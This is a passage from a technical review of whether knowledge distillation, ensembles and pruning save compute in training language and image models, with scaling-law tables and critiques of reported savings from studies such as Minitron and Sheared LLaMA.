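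The cause of the gap is less clear. Busbridge and colleagues offer a mathematical example in which the function to be learned is a sum of many components. The teacher can represent the first $m$ of them and the student the first $n$, and each has a limit on the total size of its coefficients. Once $m$ exceeds $n$, every component added to the teacher uses up some of its limit, which shrinks the coefficients of the components that the student can copy. The student learns these smaller coefficients, and its error rises. The example produces a capacity gap only because of the limit, since without it the additional components would leave the student unchanged. Large language models don't generally get worse at what small models can do, so this explanation is doubtful for real teachers.

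A second demonstration is more convincing because the team put no such limit on the teacher. They trained small networks on a puzzle that mixes easy cases, where the answer is a marked position, with harder ones, where the network has to look up a value at that position and find a match elsewhere. As its teacher grew, a student of medium width first improved and then got worse. Giving a teacher of fixed width more training data had a similar effect. Measurements on the language models also suggest that students had trouble imitating better teachers. The student's predictions diverged further from the teacher's with every improvement in the teacher, and students matched the teacher least well where it was most confident.

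### Four ways to count the teacher

Whether distillation saves compute depends on who pays for the teacher. With the usual approximations, a distilled student costs

$$C\approx 6N_SD_S+\delta_{\text{out}}\,2N_TD_S+\delta_{\text{train}}\,6N_TD_T,$$

where $N_T$ and $D_T$ are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's forward pass over the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training. Each $\delta$ is 1 if the developer has to pay that cost and 0 if not. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count that includes attention over long texts, but the structure is the same.

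Training the 1-billion-parameter student above takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Producing the 7-billion-parameter teacher's outputs for 100 billion tokens takes 1.4 × 10²¹, more than twice as much, and training the teacher takes 5.9 × 10²¹. The table compares the distilled student, whose loss is 2.205 in every case, with a student of the same size that gets the whole budget for ordinary training.

| Costs counted | Total FLOPs | Tokens for ordinary training | Loss of ordinary training |
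|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 6 × 10²⁰ | 100 billion | 2.240 |
| Plus teacher's outputs | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 333 billion | 2.179 |
| Plus teacher's training, with outputs free | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 1.1 trillion | 2.140 |
| Everything | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 1.3 trillion | 2.136 |

Distillation beats ordinary training only in the first row. Ordinary training would need about 185 billion tokens to match it there, so the compute multiplier is about 1.9. If the developer has to run the teacher, the student would improve more if that compute were used to train it on more text. When all compute is counted, distillation takes about seven times as much as ordinary training to reach the same loss.

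The first row is realistic if someone has already saved the teacher's outputs. If many students share one set of outputs, each saves about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so after roughly fifteen students the savings match the compute used to train the teacher and generate its outputs. Storage is a problem, though, because a full distribution over a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens takes 129 kilobytes per position. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that storing the outputs for 2 trillion tokens would take 260 petabytes. They found that keeping only the 128 most likely tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11, but adding the actual next token to the target, with a mixing weight of 0.7 on the teacher, removed nearly all of that increase.

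A developer can also choose a teacher that takes less compute to run. Since only the teacher's loss matters, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 600 billion tokens would teach this student as well as the 7-billion-parameter one does. Producing its outputs would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs instead of 1.4 × 10²¹, which brings distillation close to breaking even in the second row. Training it would take almost twice as much compute as training the 7-billion-parameter model, so it is worthwhile only if someone else has already trained it or many students will use it. The best teacher is compute-optimal if only the compute for training it counts, but small and trained for as long as possible if only the compute for its outputs counts. If both count, the best choice moves from the first kind to the second as the budget grows.

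Reported gains from distillation often leave out the compute used to train and run the teacher. In *Gemma 2* (2024), a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens did better with a 7-billion-parameter teacher than without one. Running that teacher takes 14 billion operations per token and training the student takes 12 billion, so the distilled run used more than twice the compute, even without counting the teacher's training. The comparison shows that a student learns more from each token with a teacher, but not that using the extra compute for a teacher works better than using it to train on more text.

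### Where ordinary training catches up

Distillation has a limited advantage even when only the student's training is counted. The next table shows this by keeping the same student and teacher and varying the number of tokens.

| Student's tokens | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.375 | 2.279 |
| 100 billion | 2.240 | 2.205 |
| 1 trillion | 2.142 | 2.138 |
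| 10 trillion | 2.103 | 2.111 |
| Unlimited | 2.079 | 2.095 |

At 20 billion tokens, distillation gives a multiplier of about 2.8. Distillation and ordinary training perform equally well at around 2 trillion tokens, and ordinary training does better beyond that. The differences at the largest token counts are smaller than the error of the scaling laws, so the exact crossing point is uncertain, but Busbridge and colleagues saw the same reversal in their measured runs.

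The crossing point rises with the size of the student, because a larger model keeps improving for longer as it trains on more text, which leaves more training for distillation to speed up. For a 7-billion-parameter student with a teacher of Chinchilla's size, the laws give a crossing point of around 10 trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation, but it illustrates the trend. Larger students also need better teachers. In the second set of runs, every teacher improved the 198-million-parameter student, but only those with the largest budget improved the 1.82-billion-parameter student.

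Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distillation reduces the data needed by about a third for a 500-million-parameter student with a target loss of 2.4, and by about half for a 10-billion-parameter student with a target loss of 2.2. They put the compute savings at a quarter for the smaller student and half for the larger. They say these figures include the teacher's training, but they also find that distillation never saves compute when that training is counted, so the figures probably leave it out.

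Ordinary training catches up because distillation exchanges noise for the teacher's errors, and with unlimited text the noise averages out. The student then reaches the best loss possible for its size. A teacher doesn't change which functions a network of that size can represent, so distillation can't reach a lower loss. It can match that loss only if the teacher's errors and the capacity gap both stop mattering. When Busbridge and colleagues calculated the limit of their law with the best possible teacher for each student size, it agreed with the limit of ordinary training. Any other teacher leaves the student with a higher loss. They hadn't built the agreement into the formula, so it is some evidence that the law still behaves sensibly far beyond the data.

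This argument assumes that training finds the best function a network can represent. If training on real text tended to get stuck, a teacher might lead the student to a solution it would otherwise miss. These runs show no sign of this in the average loss on web text, but they can't rule it out for a particular skill. The students' scores on easy English benchmarks followed their losses closely, but most models scored near chance on school mathematics and MMLU.

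When the budget had to cover training a teacher for a single student, ordinary training on the same total budget did better than distillation at every student size, except at very large budgets, where the two were about equal. Busbridge and colleagues say this is expected, because otherwise an indirect route would beat optimizing the student's loss directly. But no theorem proves that the direct route must be the fastest, and large models do learn more from each token than small ones. The fitted laws support the conclusion better than this argument does. In the example, the compute used to train the teacher could instead train the student on nearly a trillion extra tokens, and no teacher makes distillation on 100 billion tokens as effective as that.

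The result applies only to distilling one student from the full probability distributions of one larger teacher. Developers often use "distillation" for the simpler method of training a student on text the teacher writes. Busbridge and colleagues expect similar limits with that method but didn't test for them. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that even a small or undertrained teacher can improve a larger student.

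### The patient teacher

One well-known result seems to contradict all this. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) argue that distillation works best when it goes on for a very long time, which is when ordinary training should have caught up. Their student was a ResNet-50, and their teacher was an image network that took about ten times as much compute to run. On four datasets of 1,020 to 76,000 training images, the student eventually matched the teacher's accuracy and didn't overfit even after a million epochs. The same network trained from scratch on the labels did much worse. On ImageNet, 9,600 epochs of distillation brought the student to 82.8%, 4.4 points better than an earlier version of the same network.

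Busbridge and colleagues list several differences between the two studies, including the type of data, the number of possible answers and the amount of repetition, and say they don't know which one matters. Repetition is the best candidate. A network trained in the ordinary way on 1,020 labeled images soon memorizes the labels. Beyer and colleagues cropped the images at random and blended pairs of them, then ran the teacher on each altered image to get a new target. The original label may no longer be right for a badly cropped or blended image, but the teacher's output is still a valid target for a student meant to copy it. The student therefore had a practically endless supply of new examples, while the network trained on labels did not.

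Their other experiments support this explanation. When they computed the teacher's answer once per image and reused it, the student overfitted, which on ImageNet happened after about 600 epochs. The teacher had also learned from a larger version of ImageNet, which gave it knowledge that the small datasets lacked, but this can't fully explain the student's gains. A ResNet-50 first trained on the same larger dataset did much better than one trained from scratch, and better than a student distilled for only 100 epochs, but a student distilled for longer eventually overtook it.

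In the language experiments, by contrast, the additional tokens were mostly new text, each with its own correct answer, so ordinary training always provided new information. The effect of a teacher therefore depends on how much data is available. When fresh data is plentiful, a teacher speeds up training at first but later limits the student's improvement, whereas when data is scarce, it can keep providing information after the student has learned all it can from the labels.

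Good web text is somewhere between these cases. A 1-billion-parameter student reaches the crossing point at about 2 trillion tokens, which DCLM-Baseline can supply without repetition. For a 7-billion-parameter student the estimate is about 10 trillion, but DCLM-Baseline has only 3.8 trillion, so ordinary training would have to repeat text or use worse text. A teacher might then keep its advantage for longer. Busbridge and colleagues repeated little text, and only in their longest runs, so their law can't predict how much longer.

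## Distillation from equal, weaker or combined teachers

A student model can learn from a teacher of its own size, a weaker teacher, or several small models acting together. These methods rarely save compute once the teachers' compute is included, but they can help the student learn more from a fixed amount of text.

### An equal teacher

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using every combination of four model sizes (0.7 to 8 billion parameters) and six amounts of text (10 to 300 billion tokens). Each teacher taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters for 50 billion tokens. The student's loss combined the teacher's probabilities with the actual next tokens, and Lu and Liu tried six mixing weights for each teacher and reported the best. The table shows how much some of the teachers improved the student compared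 with training it without a teacher. "Other text" is the average over 11 collections, including news, computer code and legal judgments, and the last column is the average over 15 benchmarks.

| Teacher | Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu | Perplexity on other text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7 billion, 50 billion | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
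| 1.7 billion, 50 billion (same as the student) | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion, 30 billion | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8 billion, 300 billion | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

The teacher in the third row differs from the student only in its random seed, yet the student improved on all three measures. The student also had lower perplexity than its teacher on FineWeb-Edu and on each of the 11 other collections. It could do this only because it also trained on the actual next tokens. When Lu and Liu trained the student on the teacher's probabilities alone, its perplexity on FineWeb-Edu was 5.9% worse than without a teacher.

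This teacher differed slightly from the student because the seed also determined which text each model was trained on. No run repeated any text and the longest used 300 billion tokens, so the pool of training text was at least that large. On average, then, at most a sixth of the teacher's text was also in the student's. Some of the gain may come from the tens of billions of tokens that only the teacher was trained on.

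The evidence for weaker teachers is mixed. Lu and Liu point to the teacher in the first row, which had fewer parameters than the student and was trained on less text, but raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.3%. Nearly nine-tenths of that gain comes from five benchmarks on which the student without a teacher scores within 1.5 points of random guessing. On the other ten, the average gain is about 0.2%. The improvements in perplexity on text other than FineWeb-Edu are more convincing. When the student had 8 billion parameters and the teacher 3.8 billion, both trained on 50 billion tokens, the student's perplexity got 0.6% worse on FineWeb-Edu but 4.8% better on other text.

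Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student gave the largest benchmark gain, ahead of the two larger teachers. This is consistent with the capacity gap, though the lead is small. If Lu and Liu had used one mixing weight for all three measures, the gain from the same-size teacher would fall from 4.3% to 3.2%, compared with 2.8% for each of the larger teachers.

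### What an equal teacher costs

When the teacher was the same size as the student and had been trained on 300 billion tokens, the student reached a perplexity of 11.77 on FineWeb-Edu, compared with 12.17 without a teacher and 10.17 for the teacher. Training the teacher took about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Distillation took another 7 × 10²⁰ and produced a worse model of the same size, so a developer who already has the teacher has no use for the student.

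Distilling from the 50-billion-token teacher is no better justified. Training the teacher doubles the compute, and running it on the student's text adds a third of the compute used to train the student. The same total would be enough for ordinary training on about 117 billion tokens. Judging from the teachers' perplexities, that would bring the student's perplexity to about 11.0, whereas distillation brought it to 12.05.

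Even without counting the compute used to train the teacher, distillation saves little on text similar to the training data. Ordinary training would need about 65 billion tokens to match the student's perplexity of 11.77, 30% more than the student saw, but running the teacher raises the student's compute by about 33%. Distillation does better on other text, where the student matched a model trained on about 80 billion tokens.

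An older, smaller model may be a more practical teacher. In the test with the 8-billion-parameter student, running the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher added only 16% to the student's compute. The student improved on other text about as much as it would have with a third more training text. A developer who already has such a model might therefore save some compute, but only if they can accept a slightly worse fit to the main training text.

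These gains may shrink in longer runs. When teacher and student both trained on 300 billion tokens, an equal teacher improved perplexity on FineWeb-Edu by 0.2%, compared with 1.0% at 50 billion tokens with the same mixing weight. The gain on other text fell only from 3.0% to 2.8%.

### Unlimited compute and a fixed stock of text

A teacher that needs a lot of compute may be worthwhile if a developer is short of text rather than compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of web text grows by about 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. They therefore asked how low the loss can go with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. Their models had 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and most experiments used 200 million tokens of filtered web text, which would be compute-optimal for a model of only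 about 10 million parameters.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, more compute soon stopped helping. The loss rose after too many epochs, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million parameters. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs separately for each size. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

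$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where $N$ is in billions of parameters. According to this fit, no single model trained this way on the same text would get below 3.43, however large it was.

Kim and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text, then averaged their logits to make each prediction. An ensemble of only three 300-million-parameter models reached a loss below 3.43. As the number of members $K$ increased, the gap between the loss and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to $1/K$. The best settings for a large ensemble used twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as those for one model. These settings made each member memorize more of its training text and perform worse alone, but they improved the ensemble. With them, the estimated limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models was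 3.27.

The combined recipe increases both the number and size of the members. The table compares it with the other two recipes. Data efficiency is how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe | Estimated best loss | Data efficiency at that loss | Highest efficiency measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| One heavily regularized model | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09, with 1.4 billion parameters |
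| Combined | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75, with five models of 1.4 billion |

The measured 3.75 is more reliable than 5.17, which depends on extrapolating from only a few points to infinitely many members, and again from only a few points to infinitely large members.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. As the text increased, the loss fell at nearly the same rate for all three recipes, with scaling exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If that continues, using the combined recipe will always be equivalent to having about five times as much text. Confirming this for the largest training runs would require experiments with thousands of times more text.

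Kim and colleagues also tried ensembles on a model that had already been pretrained. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and eight copies together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. One copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but the comparison favours the ensemble because the 73-billion-token run didn't use smaller batches, which alone had raised the score of a single copy trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

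### From an ensemble to one small model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to use as one of its members. Kim and colleagues removed this cost by distillation, but with text written by the teachers in place of their probabilities:

1. Train eight models of 300 million parameters on the 200 million real tokens.
2. Let each model generate text without a prompt, for a total of 10 billion tokens. Text from the separate members made better students than text from the averaged ensemble.
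3. Train a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture with nine generated tokens for every real one. This run used 33.4 billion tokens, including repeats.

The ensemble of eight small models had a loss of 3.32, and the student reached 3.36. The best single model of the student's size had a loss of 3.57 without distillation, so the student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. That percentage is relative to this ensemble, not to the combined recipe's limit of 3.17. On the fitted curves, the student's loss corresponds to a data efficiency of just under three.

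The student's loss was below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained on the real text. With text fixed at 200 million tokens, no amount of compute would let that method match the student, so the compute multiplier over it is infinite. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation can't lower the loss floor, but the two results are compatible because they studied students with a nearly unlimited supply of fresh text.

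Training the eight teachers, generating the text and training the student used about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, 27 times as much as training the best single model of the same size.

A single teacher produced part of the gain. Kim and colleagues took one 300-million-parameter model with the ensemble settings. Its loss was 3.71 because it had memorized too much. A student of the same size, trained on text the teacher generated, reached 3.43. Unlike Lu and Liu's equal teacher, this one was trained on no text that the student lacked, so the improvement can't have come from extra data.

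The real text was still essential. With the same total number of training tokens, a student trained on equal parts real and generated text had a loss of 3.44, while one trained only on generated text had a loss of 4.07, well above its teacher's.

### Teachers and pruned datasets

A teacher can also make up for discarded data. In *Distilling the Knowledge in Data Pruning*, Ben Baruch, Botach and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on a full dataset, then used it to teach a new network of the same design on a pruned version. The student's training gave equal weight to the labels and the teacher's predictions. On ImageNet, a student trained on a random 30% of the images was about as accurate as a network trained on all of them without a teacher. With a random 70%, the student was 1.6 points more accurate.

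Choosing the images carefully brought little benefit to students with a teacher. Every selection method worked about equally well when the team kept a large share of the data, and random selection did at least as well as any other method when they kept little. With 10% of ImageNet, a teacher raised top-5 accuracy from 82.4% to 87.2% for random images and from 62.5% to 82.5% for "hard" images, those with the highest EL2N scores.

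The teacher had trained on all of the data, so this result doesn't mean that 30% of it contains everything needed for full accuracy. If every run lasts the same number of epochs, training the student takes about 30% of the compute of a full run, and running the teacher adds roughly 10%. That saves around 60% if the teacher already exists, which could help a developer who needs to train many variants of a network. If the teacher has to be trained for only one student, the total is about 1.4 full runs, and the student is no more accurate than the teacher.

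Distillation can help even when the teacher was not trained on the student's images. In another experiment, Ben Baruch and colleagues trained the teacher on 70% of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and drew the student's images from the remaining 30%. When the student trained on half of those remaining images, distillation raised its accuracy by 14.5 points.

Ben Baruch and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the result for random selection may not apply to web text. ImageNet is already curated, whereas a random sample of Common Crawl is mostly text that a good filter would discard.

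### Why an equal teacher helps

One possible explanation is that the teacher acts as a regularizer, which stops the student from memorizing its data or becoming too confident. Kim and colleagues' experiments support this. A 300-million-parameter model trained only on the real text needed a weight decay of 1.6, but the distilled students did best at the ordinary 0.1, apparently because the generated text already provided much of the regularization.

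Memorization can't explain Lu and Liu's results as easily, since their students saw the training text only once. They argue that their measurements rule out regularization as an explanation. Distillation improved perplexity by at most about 1% on tokens that the student without a teacher predicted easily, but by 4 to 12% on the hardest ones. By contrast, label smoothing, a regularizer that moves a little probability from the correct answer to all the others, should help most on easy tokens.

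This is evidence only against label smoothing, whose effect Lu and Liu calculated from a formula instead of training a model with it. Other regularizers may not follow the same pattern. Most of their improved students also made less confident predictions than the student trained without a teacher, as they would with a regularizer. Lower confidence may be why distillation helped more on unfamiliar text, where confident mistakes are more common.

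Less noisy targets explain the pattern across tokens better. A teacher's probabilities add most where many continuations are possible, as Xie and colleagues' theory predicts. Noise also averages out with more text, which would explain why the gain on FineWeb-Edu shrank in the longer runs. Ben Baruch and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. The images that pruning methods rank as hardest are often blurred or ambiguous, so their labels are unreliable. When the team kept only the hardest 10% of CIFAR-100, relying entirely on the teacher was more than 8 points better than weighting the teacher and the labels equally, but when they kept 70%, equal weighting was better by more than a point.

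Lu and Liu offer more direct evidence that the teacher passes on knowledge, but the way they selected tokens weakens it. They picked tokens that were among the ten most likely predictions of the teacher but not of the student trained without one. Distillation improved perplexity on these tokens by 30 to 40%. However, almost any newly trained model would do better than that student on tokens chosen because the student had missed them. Their analysis doesn't include a student retrained without a teacher from a different seed, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from this selection.

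Kim and colleagues favour Allen-Zhu and Li's 2023 theory of why ensembles help. The theory is that when several features of the data can each lead to the right answer, a single network tends to learn only some of them, and separately trained networks learn different ones. An ensemble therefore has more features to use, and distillation can pass them on to one student. In support, Kim and colleagues report that training ten models jointly as parts of one network lowered the loss by only 0.02 compared with a single model.

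That result could also occur if the models learned the same features. Separately trained models make partly independent errors, and averaging $K$ independent errors reduces their variance as $1/K$, which is close to the rate at which the ensembles improved. Joint training would remove this benefit too, because the members' errors would no longer be independent.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, self-distillation implicitly ensembles two models, the teacher and the new student. But on the $1/K$ trend, an ensemble of two 300-million-parameter models would have a loss of about 3.46 to 3.49, and the self-distilled student reached 3.43. Something else must have helped, most likely that the 10 billion tokens of generated text made the 200 million real tokens harder to memorize.

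### The price of using less text

The combined recipe would take an enormous amount of compute at full size. Kim and colleagues found that the best settings hardly change when parameters and tokens grow in proportion, so their best measured ensemble can be extrapolated to larger datasets. For the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, it would have five models with about 27 trillion parameters each. Training them for even eight epochs would take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, roughly 50 times the compute of the largest training runs that Mohri and colleagues cite.

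In return, the ensemble would match what the standard recipe achieves with about 14 trillion tokens of equally good text. A looser filter such as RefinedWeb's would supply more than twice that amount with far less compute, but the text would be of lower quality. Methods like this one use compute to make up for missing text, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* acknowledges that they may increase total pretraining compute. If pretraining compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a run 50 times larger than today's would be possible in less than three years.

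## Pruning a large model compared with training a small one

A distilled student starts from random weights, whereas a pruned model keeps part of the large model. Pruning saves a lot of compute if someone else has already trained the large model. If the developer has to train it too, the saving depends on the pruning method and on how long the pruned model trains afterwards, and there may be no saving at all.

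### Removing single weights

The simplest way to prune a model is to remove the weights closest to zero. This works badly in large language models because a few of their internal signals are far larger than the rest, so a small weight on a large signal can matter more than a large weight on a small one.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which takes the signals into account. A developer runs a small sample of text through the model and records the inputs to every layer. The weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, then gets the score

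$$s_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ in the sample. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 20 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 scores only 0.5. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output and leaves the others unchanged.

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, also adjust the weights that remain, so that each layer's outputs on the sample stay as close as possible to the original ones. The matrix $H=XX^{\top}$ records how strongly the layer's inputs vary together. Removing weight $w_m$ causes an error of $\varepsilon_m$, provided that the other weights change by $\delta_m$:

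$$\varepsilon_m=\frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}},\qquad \delta_m=-\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}.$$

If two inputs usually rise and fall together, a larger weight on one can make up for the missing weight on the other. If the inputs are uncorrelated, no such correction is possible, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the square of Wanda's score.

Finding the best correction separately for every row of weights would take too long in a large model. SparseGPT instead goes through the columns in a fixed order and corrects only the weights in later columns. As *SpenseGPT* (2026) explains, all rows can then share the same inverse matrices, even though each row loses different weights. On a single GPU, Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, in under 4.5 hours. They removed up to 60% of its weights with little loss of accuracy. Simply removing the smallest weights did noticeable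 damage beyond 10% and ruined the model beyond 30%.

### Removing channels and layers

Structured pruning scores larger parts of the network. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, developed a method called Minitron at the chip company NVIDIA:

1. Run 1,024 samples of text through the parent. Score each attention head, neuron and embedding channel by the size of its output.
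2. Score each layer by deleting it and measuring how much the perplexity rises. A faster way is to compare the direction of the layer's output with that of its input, since a layer that hardly changes the direction is probably dispensable.
3. List the shapes that would give the desired number of parameters, and cut the parent down to each one by deleting the lowest-scoring parts.
4. Train each candidate on 1.8 billion tokens, choose the best and train it for longer, with the parent as its teacher.

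Width pruning makes a network narrower by removing channels, neurons and heads, while depth pruning removes layers. When Muralidharan and colleagues reduced a 15-billion-parameter model to about half its size, width pruning gave a loss of 2.05 after brief retraining, compared with 2.16 for depth pruning, even though depth pruning left more parameters. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) also found width pruning more accurate for halving Llama 3.1 8B.

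Retraining is essential because structured pruning usually breaks the model at first. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed channels from an 8-billion-parameter model whose perplexity on Wikipedia text was 9.0. The perplexity jumped to over 36,000, then returned to 9.0 after the smaller model had trained on 50 billion tokens. Sparse pruning does less damage, but average accuracy on eight benchmarks still fell from 74.0% to 67.0% when the same team used Wanda to remove half the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

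A fair test of pruning therefore compares retraining from the inherited weights with training from random ones.

### Image networks trained from scratch

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, made this comparison for image classifiers. They took the small networks produced by six structured pruning methods, replaced the inherited weights with random ones and trained the networks again. Some runs lasted as many epochs as the large network's training, and others lasted longer so that the total compute was about the same.

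The inherited weights were of little use. In one ImageNet test, a pruned and fine-tuned ResNet-34 reached 72.6% accuracy. The same small network trained from scratch reached 72.8% when trained for the same number of epochs and 73.0% in the longer training run. Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning is useful mainly for finding a good network shape, which a developer can then train from scratch.

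With sparse pruning, at least on ImageNet, fine-tuning the pruned network worked better than training it from scratch. A ResNet-50 that had lost 60% of its convolutional weights reached 76.1% accuracy after fine-tuning, but only 74.9% when trained from scratch in the longer run. That run was limited to twice the usual number of epochs, so it used somewhat less compute than the large network had. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) replied that newer methods, which adapt the weights while choosing what to prune, beat training from random weights.

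### Savings that leave out the parent

For language models, the best-known claims are much more favourable to pruning. In *Sheared LLaMA*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023) cut Meta's LLaMA2-7B to 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters. Their method gives every layer, head and channel a mask, which is a number that training pushes towards 0 (remove) or 1 (keep). A penalty forces the network into a chosen shape. Learning the masks took 0.4 billion tokens, and the pruned model then trained on another 50 billion. It recovered quickly on computer code but slowly on general web text, so the team kept shifting the training mixture towards the types of data on which the model was furthest behind.

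Xia and colleagues report that their pruned 2.7-billion-parameter model matched OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, which was trained on a trillion tokens, using 3% as much compute. That figure excludes the compute Meta used to train LLaMA2-7B, the model they pruned. That training covered 2 trillion tokens and took about 8 × 10²² FLOPs, compared with about 1.6 × 10²² for OpenLLaMA. When it is included, the pruned model needed about five times as much compute as OpenLLaMA.

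Xia and colleagues defend their claim by comparing their pruned 1.3-billion-parameter model with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. The pruned model scored slightly higher, 51.0 against 50.0, even though TinyLlama was trained on more text than the pruned model and its parent, LLaMA2-7B, combined. But each token takes about six times as much compute in the 7-billion-parameter parent as in TinyLlama, so training TinyLlama took only a quarter as much compute as training the other two.

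A smaller experiment by the same team is more persuasive because all its models were trained on the same dataset. The team pruned a model with 410 million parameters to 160 million and retrained it on 33 billion tokens. It scored 45.8, while an ordinary model of that size scored 43.6 after 300 billion tokens. Including the parent's training, the pruned model took 2.7 times as much compute as the ordinary one. However, when the team trained the ordinary model further, the pruned model still overtook it after the same number of additional tokens.

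Muralidharan and colleagues are clearer about how much compute the parent model takes. Their 8-billion-parameter Minitron model was trained on 94 billion tokens, 40 times fewer than NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron-3 8B, and scored 63.8% on MMLU against Nemotron-3's 54.7%. Part of that gain probably comes from the parent, a newer model trained on 8 trillion tokens. For a family of models with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters, they calculate that pruning cuts total training compute by a factor of only 1.8, because the 15-billion-parameter model still has to be trained in full. One training step takes 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for the largest model, 2.5 × 10¹⁷ for the middle one and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the smallest. Training all three from scratch therefore takes 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per step of a full training run, whereas training the largest and pruning it to make the other two takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷.

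By the same figures, a developer who wants only the 8-billion-parameter model would need 1.8 times more compute with pruning than without it. Later papers often repeat the larger savings without this qualification. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Sheared LLaMA's use of 3% of the compute, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) cites Minitron's use of less than 3% of the original training data.

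Pruning a large model gives better results than training a small one from scratch if the compute used to train the large model, or parent, is not counted. Muralidharan and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models with equal compute, including the compute to run the teacher. A model that started from random weights scored 46.2% on HellaSwag and 24.4% on MMLU, no better than guessing. Starting from pruned weights raised the HellaSwag score to 50.9% but left MMLU almost unchanged at 24.6%. Adding the parent as a teacher raised MMLU to 37.8%, with almost no further gain on HellaSwag.

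### Six methods and two comparisons

Xu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the image study, ran the most thorough test on language models. They trained a parent model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. They then pruned it with six methods and retrained each pruned model on 50 billion new tokens, without distillation. The main setting, nominally 50% pruning, left about 4.5 billion of the 8 billion parameters.

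Each pruned model was compared with two models of the same shape that started from random weights. One trained on only the 50 billion tokens used for retraining, so comparing it with the pruned model shows what the inherited weights add. The other trained on all 250 billion tokens, the combined total for the parent and the pruned model. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks. In the 2:4 versions of Wanda and SparseGPT, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, while the unstructured versions can have zeros anywhere.

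| Method | What it removes | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | Layers | 60.7 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron width | Channels | 59.9 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | Channels and heads | 57.7 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Channels | 58.4 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | Single weights | 61.5 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| Wanda, unstructured | Single weights | 61.6 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
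| SparseGPT, 2:4 | Single weights | 62.1 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | Single weights | 61.9 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

When the pruned model and the small model get equal training from their starting points, the pruned model does better in every comparison, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. In image networks, by contrast, even structured pruning gave no advantage.

The results of Xu and colleagues' longer comparison don't fit their summary of it well. They say that sparse pruning keeps its lead while scratch training matches or overtakes structured pruning. But FLAP, a structured method that scores a channel by how much its signal varies and how large its weights are, beat the longer scratch run by 1.4 points and had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text (7.97 against 8.82). Sheared LLaMA, also structured, led on both measures by smaller margins. SparseGPT's 2:4 version, a sparse method, was behind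 on both.

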